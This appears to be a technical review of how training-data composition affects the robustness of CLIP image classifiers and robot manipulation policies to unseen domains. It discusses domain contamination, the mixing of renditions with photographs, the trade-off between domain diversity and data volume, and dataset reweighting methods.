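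Earlier image classifiers were mostly trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, nearly all of them photographs. Their accuracy fell sharply on pictures of the same kinds of objects from other sources. Standard tests include ImageNetV2 (new photographs gathered in the same way as the originals), ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches), ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects with unusual angles and backgrounds). CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, lost much less accuracy on these tests.

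A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on these shifted tests too, so raw accuracy can't separate robustness from general quality. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for this. Researchers plot the two accuracies of many ImageNet-trained models against each other and fit a curve. For a new model,

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy the curve predicts from the ImageNet score

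Most ImageNet-trained models score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and OpenAI's CLIP models score about 6 points lower. Suppose a CLIP model scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score 63% on ImageNetV2, so the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points. If the 12-point drop holds at every accuracy, an ordinary model with 83% on ImageNet scores 71% on ImageNetV2, which is higher than the CLIP model's score, but its effective robustness is zero.

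The calculation uses only test scores, so it works for models whose training data is secret, but it can't show whether a model does well on sketches because it generalises or because it trained on millions of them.

### What researchers found in 2022

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the captions written at test time, and the loss function. Earlier studies had ruled out size as the reason by finding that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

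To test the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr. Models trained on these pictures with the text were no more robust than models trained on the same pictures with class labels. In a second test, they took a model trained on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using only the class as a label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full collection with captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

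Rewording the test captions in over a hundred ways helped no more than blending the model's answers with random guesses. Models trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. That left the training distribution as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues did not establish which feature of the distribution mattered. A wide variety of photographs might teach a model to recognise sketches, or the training data might contain sketches.

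Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared CLIP models trained on six sources of captioned images and found that no source was best on every test. Stock photos from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet.

Models trained on 7.5 million examples from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million examples from either source alone. Using all 30 million examples gave the same effective robustness as the smaller mixture, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave nearly the same effective robustness as training on the mixture, so a developer can estimate a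 mixture's robustness without training on it.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple linear classifier. Training on pooled data gives a weighted average of the classifiers that each source would give alone. If the two tests are equally hard, robustness depends on the ratio of a classifier's alignment with the shifted test to its alignment with the ordinary test. Suppose source A gives alignments of 0.4 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.5, and source B gives 0.54 and 0.6, a ratio of 0.9. An even blend has a ratio of (0.4 + 0.54)/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.67. The blend's ratio always lies between those of its sources.

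Each of the six sources already contained many styles, so these experiments could not show what a single style contributes.

### Duplicates and domain contamination

Domain contamination differs from sample contamination, in which the training data contains the test picture itself or a near-copy. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on language models, similarly distinguishes exact copies, examples with the same meaning, and examples from the same distribution.

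*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 19.8% of the images in one test set had an extremely close match in a public collection of figures from medical papers. People checked every match and found that it showed the same type of scan from the same angle, but of a different patient. Removing duplicates from the training data would leave all of these matches in place.

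Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from renditions in its training data. A 2023 study by some of the same researchers had removed the training images most similar to several test sets, and CLIP had still done well, which seemed to show that it generalised. But at least 6.4% of the filtered data, or about 12 million images, were still renditions.

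### Sorting 200 million images

The researchers started from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, which has about 200 million images. One annotator sorted 19,000 of them into photographs, renditions and ambiguous images, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine natural texture counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, counted as renditions. The ambiguous group included collages, images that are mostly text, and tattoos on a visible hand.

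They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and kept the best one for each style. They set a high confidence threshold for both, so that 98% of the accepted validation images were correct. The classifiers therefore miss many images, and the rendition classifier found only 35% of the renditions in the validation set.

With these settings, the classifiers identified 7.9% of the 200 million images as renditions and 28.4% as photographs. They left the rest as ambiguous, so 7.9% is a minimum. With their default settings, they identified 13.9% as renditions. The annotator had labelled 26% of the 19,000 images as renditions, so if that sample was representative, the true share is higher still. With the strict settings, the classifiers identified only 0.4% of ImageNet's training images as renditions.

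The confidently classified images formed two clean training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. The researchers also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images in the wrong style. The default classifiers labelled almost 10% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, as photographs.

### Training on photographs alone

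Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of the same size but with different contents. The table gives the average accuracy of models trained on 57 million images, measured on the cleaned tests.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
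| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was 22 points lower than with the random sample, a relative drop of 55%. On the original, uncleaned tests, accuracy fell less, from 40.7% to 22.0%, partly because those tests contain some photographs. The model trained only on photographs still did far better than chance, which is at most 0.5% because each rendition test has at least 200 classes. Training on photographs helps a model recognise sketches, but much less than CLIP's usual scores suggest.

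The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, which the photograph set lacks, so comparing those two sets alone can't show that clean renditions make the difference. The last two rows of the table show that they do, because those mixtures contain no ambiguous images and did at least as well on renditions as the random sample.

The pattern held at every size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on random samples of the same size. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) provides indirect support for extending this to larger training sets. It compared 84 CLIP models on ten kinds of visual variation, such as unusual poses or textures, and models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the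 same trend.

Renditions in the training data explain only part of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, the models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on the full range of web images. On sketches and other renditions, the models trained only on photographs had much lower effective robustness, close to that of models trained on ImageNet.

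The photograph set probably contained some other images. If they made up 2% of it, there were about a million of them, and the true loss without any renditions would be somewhat larger than the measured loss. The researchers also did not match the objects in the two sets. If renditions on the web show different objects from photographs, the missing objects could account for part of the gap.

### How many renditions to mix in

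With two clean sets, the researchers could vary the mixture h directly. They kept the total number of images fixed, changed the ratio of renditions to photographs, and gave accuracy on the two styles equal weight. In the paper's text, the best overall results came at ratios between 1:3 and 1:1, or 25% to 50% renditions. The caption of the corresponding plot instead gives 1:1 to 3:1, which overlaps with the text's range only at an even split. The range was about the same at every scale, but the researchers had only 16 million renditions, so they could not test an even split with more than 32 million images.

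An even split matches these equal target weights, but a developer whose users mostly submit photographs would want fewer renditions. The default mixture from the web may contain too few even for that developer. In the table, replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on photographs by 0.8. Replacing another 3 million raised accuracy on renditions by a further 1.3 points and lowered it on photographs by another 0.4. Accuracy on renditions therefore rose by about 1.8 points per million images replaced for the first 13 million, and by about 0.4 for the next 3 million.

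In a second experiment, the researchers added renditions to a fixed number of photographs, so the dataset grew. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Added renditions also improved accuracy on photographs slightly, though this benefit soon faded.

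These gains are compatible with the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that mixing dilutes robustness, because the two studies measure different things. Effective robustness compares accuracy on the shifted test with accuracy on ImageNet, so a model trained only on renditions can have very high effective robustness while being poor at photographs. Adding photographs lowers its effective robustness but makes it a better model overall. A developer choosing a mixture should therefore look at accuracy on each style as well as effective robustness.

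### Claims made without checking the training data

A high score on sketches is evidence of generalisation only if the training data contains few or no sketches. Similar scores from models with different training data don't establish generalisation, because the datasets may all contain the style. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture and different web-scale training sets. Their ImageNet-R error rates ranged from 6.3% to 9.5%, and the paper concludes that handling artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. But one would also expect similar error rates if all four sets contain millions of renditions, as LAION does.

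Checking for a style takes much less work than retraining without it. The annotator in the LAION study labelled 750 to 1,000 images an hour, so all 19,000 images took about 19 to 25 hours, and each classifier took about two hours to train on graphics processors. The 28 CLIP models took about 8,000 processor hours. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's original CLIP models this way, because OpenAI has never released their training data.

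Making a trained model forget a domain takes less compute than retraining it. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, did this with DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained CLIP to produce embeddings of DomainNet pictures that a small classifier could not tell apart from those of random noise. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities. A control model received only the ordinary training.

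| Test | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Accuracy fell on DomainNet sketches, but it also fell on photographs, and it hardly changed on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. The model seems to have become worse at recognising DomainNet pictures in particular, not sketches in general. This method is therefore a poor substitute for training without the style.

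### Evidence that models do generalise

The strongest counter-evidence comes from distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. For years, researchers tested robustness with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found many such pictures in LAION, so they are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on it. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with unrelated image patches. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was about 70 from the new test and 40 from ImageNet-C.

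Fifty-eight models and 19 people sorted the distorted pictures into 16 classes. The best models were about as accurate as the best people on three of the distortions and much more accurate on the other three. Models can therefore cope with some kinds of unfamiliar input. A few years earlier, people did far better than models, and contamination alone can't easily explain the change.

Training on the distortions still helped a great deal. One large model, first trained on two billion LAION images, averaged 57% over the six distortions, and 88% after further training on pictures with the same distortions. The test also changes only the surface of ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the large models had usually trained on in their undistorted form. A sketch differs from a photograph in more than its surface, because a person has chosen which features of the object to draw.

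Another objection is that similar training images may not be enough for good performance. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on some styles and tested them on others. For each test picture, the researchers looked up the most similar image in LAION-400M. Similarity to this image only weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would classify the picture correctly. Alignment, the similarity between the picture's embedding and that of its correct label before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero at low alignment and nearly perfect at high alignment.

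They conclude that performance depends on how well the model learned the similar data, as well as on whether the data was there. This qualifies the contamination argument without refuting it. Finding the nearest training image reveals little about how many thousands of sketches the training data contains. Alignment also nearly measures whether the original model already gets the answer right, so it is bound to predict accuracy well. The study's more useful result is that every fine-tuning method it tested did poorly on low-alignment pictures, and the newest methods did no better on them than older ones.

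### How sharp is the line between domains?

All of these results depend on how researchers separate one style from another. Between 25% and 64% of the LAION images were ambiguous, depending on how strict the classifiers were. The distinction seems reliable for clear cases. When two more annotators relabelled 3,000 images, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them, and the classifiers' measured accuracy hardly changed.

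The ambiguous images matter because web datasets contain so many of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect images with features of both styles to help a model considerably, though they did not measure this effect. If they are right, a model trained on web data without clean renditions could still learn a good deal about drawings from images such as photographs of posters and book covers. Training on clean photographs excludes these images too, so it tests the effect of removing all traces of a style, a stricter condition than developers would usually face.

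Distance between domains is also hard to measure. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and scored 33 other datasets by how much their pictures and class names differed from ImageNet's. The combined score had a correlation of −0.76 with the model's performance, compared with −0.61 for class names alone and −0.10 for pictures alone. New objects may therefore be a bigger obstacle than new styles in many of these tests, so the lack of a control for objects in the LAION experiments deserves more attention.

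Synthetic pictures avoid the problem because researchers decide exactly what the training data covers. Sethi and colleagues found that their image generators rarely drew circles of sizes or positions outside the training range. They suggest that developers may need to cover the values and combinations that users ask for, rather than rely on more data alone. They used simple shapes and leave open how far the result applies to natural images. With real images, the photograph-only experiments removed all renditions at once, whereas Kempf and colleagues left out one style and kept several others.

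## Is it better to add more domains or more data from the same ones?

If a model will be used on domains that its training data does not cover, adding new domains usually helps more than adding examples from the old ones. This holds when the new domains resemble the test domain in ways the model can use, each has enough examples to learn from, and the standard for a right answer is the same across domains. If the developer can collect data from the test domain itself, that usually helps more than adding other domains.

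### Recognising a style without having seen it

Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP models on photographs and different subsets of five other styles from DomainNet (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles called quickdraw). They chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, such as lions, pizzas and tractors, as the test classes. Each model then classified pictures of those 15 classes in one style, with all 345 classes as possible answers. The training sets for a given test style were about the same size, so added styles replaced other images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

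| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and the test style, without the test classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs and all five styles, without the test classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
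| Photographs and all five styles, complete | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Photographs and the test style, complete | 37.2 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 50.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had not trained on any DomainNet sketches. The gain depends on which styles are added. When the researchers added them one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches, while infographics and quickdraw helped little or slightly reduced it. Adding the other four styles did not improve accuracy on paintings.

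More variety lowers scores once the training data covers the test domain. When the training data included sketches of the test classes, the model trained on only photographs and sketches scored six points higher than the one trained on all five styles, because the other styles had taken the place of more useful images. The order was the same for every test style, though the gap for clip art was within the noise.

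### Why part of a style may not help

Adding sketches of the other 330 classes did not help a model recognise sketches of the 15 test classes. Accuracy was 19.2% with the added sketches and 19.5% without. When the other styles were present, it was 28.1% with the added sketches and 30.1% without. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but clip art and paintings show clearer drops when photographs are the only other data.

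Kempf and colleagues suspected that models learn a shortcut. Every sketch in training belongs to one of the 330 classes, so a model can learn that sketches always belong to one of them. Given a sketch of a lion, it may then answer "dog", because it has seen sketches of dogs but not of lions.

To test this, they replaced the sketches with others from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that are not among the 345 possible answers, so that a link between the sketch style and those classes could not favour any wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with photographs as the only other data, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with all the styles. The replacement sketches came from a different collection, which might also have affected accuracy. But accuracy also rose fairly steadily when the researchers removed the competing classes a few at a time, as expected if the model relied on the shortcut.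 An ordinary image classifier, trained on labels instead of captions, showed the same weakness.

Even the repaired model stayed about seven points below the one that had trained on sketches of the test classes. When the researchers gradually added those sketches, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number, and the gap closed only once all of them were included.

### Why quickdraw failed

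No model scored above 4.8% on doodles of classes it had not seen as doodles. A model trained on all the styles classified doodles of the classes it had seen as doodles with 50.7% accuracy, but this ability did not extend to the other classes.

Kempf and colleagues propose that a model can recognise its first doodle of a lion only if it uses some of the same features for the doodle as for photographs and paintings of lions. Half of the captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which might have taught the model to represent doodles separately, so the researchers retrained it with neutral captions. The embeddings of doodles then lay close to those of other styles, but accuracy on unseen classes was still only 0.7%.

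They then identified, in the layers before the final embedding, the neurons that most influenced the model's answer for each class and style, and compared them across styles. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles, and the connections between the neurons were less similar (0.22, against 0.27 for the rest). The model seems to produce similar embeddings for doodles through a separate mechanism, which works only for the doodles it was trained on.

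Styles also shared more features where generalisation improved. Compared with training on photographs alone, training on the other styles raised the overlap between styles in a class's most important features by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. This evidence is correlational, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove that shared features cause the improvement.

Adding variety helped less when the collection of photographs was larger. Most of the results come from about half a million images. With a base set of about 10 million, accuracy on sketches was already 48.3% before the researchers added any styles, probably because of domain contamination, and it rose to 51.2% afterwards.

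### When more data from the same domains does not help

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, kept the training domains fixed and increased the number of examples. In one experiment, a small network learned to tell birds from cats in pictures that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees. More training pictures reduced its error on pictures rotated by slightly different angles. At large angles, the error stayed high and did not fall steadily, and for some targets it rose again as the training set grew.

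The pattern was the same for blur. As the network trained on more sharp and slightly blurred pictures, it improved steadily on mild blur but not on extreme blur. More examples of paintings and sketches quickly cut the error on cartoons, while more examples from other pairs of styles barely lowered the error on some targets. Error fell steadily when the network trained on one photograph collection and was tested on another, presumably because the collections were so alike.

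Zhang and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the error. In this report's notation, the error L_t on a test domain t satisfies

L_t ≤ h*_1 L_1 + ... + h*_K L_K + δ + ε + λ

Here h* is the mixture of training domains closest to the test domain, and δ is the distance between them. Distance measures how well a classifier could tell two domains apart. ε is the largest distance between any two training domains, and λ measures how much the correct labels differ between the test domain and the mixture.

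More examples from the same domains can reduce only the errors L_1 to L_K. Adding a domain never moves the closest mixture further from the test domain, so δ falls or stays the same. But the new domain may lie far from the old ones, which raises ε. Under the bound, a new domain can therefore help or hurt.

The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it does not imply that the error must stay high. It counts a test domain as covered if the domain lies within ε of some mixture, which is a generous standard. No mixture of upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60 degrees contains one rotated by 30 degrees. The experiments are better evidence than the bound, but they used small networks and images no more than 64 pixels wide.

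A better training method might get more out of the same domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared eight algorithms designed for unseen domains with plain pooled training, which combines all the training domains and minimises the average error. For each of the seven image datasets in their test suite, DomainBed, they left out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tuned every method equally. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

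Plain pooling averaged 67.0% accuracy on the domains left out of training. The best alternative scored 67.2%, and none of the eight alternatives beat pooling by more than one point under any of three ways of choosing settings. Pooling also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute partly to a larger network and to data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies). Group DRO, which gives more weight to high-loss domains, scored 33.7% on DomainNet, compared with 41.2% for pooling.

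*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* shows that special algorithms are a poor substitute for an additional domain, but it compares them on fixed sets of domains, so it does not show how much an additional domain helps. One reason the algorithms fall short, according to *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), is that the penalties they add to the training objective may also raise the error on the training domains, which harms performance everywhere.

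### Rooms, objects and demonstrations

The choice between adding domains and collecting more data from the same ones matters most in robotics, where people have to record most of the data by hand. A robot usually learns a task by imitating demonstrations, and the useful test is whether it can do the task in a room or with an object it has never encountered.

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers. They trained robots to pour water and place a computer mouse on its pad, varying the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations. Testers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 in new rooms or with new objects. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of training rooms, objects, or room-object pairs. More rooms helped even when the total number of demonstrations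 stayed the same.

Extra demonstrations helped up to about 50 per room-object pair, or 400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Using several objects per room helped when there were few rooms, but made almost no difference with 16 rooms. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend many rooms, one object in each, and about 50 demonstrations per pair. They tested this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected enough data in an afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in eight new rooms with new objects.

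Thirty-two rooms were enough only because the robot's vision network had already learned from a large image collection. When the same network was trained from scratch, the score on pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each robot also learned only one task, so the experiments do not show how well it would do on a new one.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, pretrained a model on each of three equal-sized samples from a collection of over a million demonstrations, then fine-tuned all three models on the same four target tasks. The average score was 0.33 for the sample with few scenes, 0.36 for the sample of tasks most relevant to the targets, and 0.46 for the sample spread over all tasks and scenes. The broad sample gave the highest score even though a smaller share of its demonstrations used the skills that the target tasks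 needed (59% against 71%).

### Variety that confuses the model

Some kinds of variety did not help in the same study. A model pretrained on one type of robot adapted to other types at least as well as one pretrained on a large collection from many robots, even though that collection included the test robot. The two collections also differed in quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of robots. Differences in how fast people demonstrated the same movement hurt performance, because similar scenes were then followed by different actions in the training data. Removing these differences improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data would have.

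Such inconsistency raises λ, the term for disagreement about correct answers in Zhang and colleagues' bound. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, where adding data causes interference if different robots record their observations and actions in incompatible formats. The developers converted the data to a consistent format before training on about 38,100 hours of it.

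Variety can also spread a small budget too thinly. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation*, consider a developer who adapts a pretrained model to a particular robot with tens or hundreds of demonstrations. Let D be the number of demonstrations, K the number of distinct conditions, such as object positions, and p the number of ways in which conditions vary. Their bound on the error has the form

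c_1 √(K/D) + c_2 K^(−1/p)

The first term is the noise from having only D/K demonstrations of each condition. The second is the error on conditions that lie between those in the data. Suppose both constants are 1 and objects can move in two directions on a table (p = 2). With 100 demonstrations, ten positions with ten demonstrations each give a bound of 0.63, while a hundred positions with one demonstration each, or one position with a hundred, give 1.1. If the budget grows to 400, the best plan is 20 positions with 20 demonstrations each, so the number of positions and the number of demonstrations per position should grow together.

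The derivation assumes that the robot copies what it learned at the nearest position. A real network also learns from neighbouring positions, so having only one demonstration per position is probably less harmful than the formula implies. In tests on real robots, success did rise and then fall as the number of positions grew. Lin and colleagues could favour breadth more strongly because they had enough demonstrations to give every room about 50.

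### Reweighting the domains a developer already has

A developer who cannot collect new data can still change how much weight each existing dataset gets in training. *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) adapts DoReMi to robot data. DoReMi sets the weights by comparing a model's loss with that of a reference model. Robot datasets are small enough for the reference model to memorise, which would leave it with almost no loss on any of them and make the comparison meaningless, so *Re-Mix* stops its training early. It also converts each dataset's actions to a common scale. Without this step, a test dataset of random movements received 94% of the weight, rather than 16%.

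On 11 datasets from different robots, Re-Mix beat the natural mixture by 38% on average and expert-chosen weights by 32%. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the data, the success rates over 40 attempts each were 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for the expert weights and 37.5% for the natural mixture. Reweighting made no notable difference on the full Bridge V2 dataset, where the domains were 32 scenes with the same type of robot. Hejna and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already fit every scene well.

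*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) reduced the compute needed for the search by using a proxy model with 15 million parameters. Across seven domains, models trained on the natural mixture succeeded in 64.1% of attempts, compared with 68.4% for equal shares, 74.8% for Re-Mix and 76.2% for ProMix. The difference between Re-Mix and ProMix is within the margin of error. The natural mixture scored lowest partly because table wiping made up half of the data. ProMix's weights raised success in the weakest domain from 51.4% to 68.5%.

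These gains are for robots and kinds of task that the training data covered. Hejna and colleagues also tested their policies on their own robots, in a laboratory that none of the datasets included. The policies failed until the researchers added 25 demonstrations of each of three tasks from the new setting, at 5% of the mixture.
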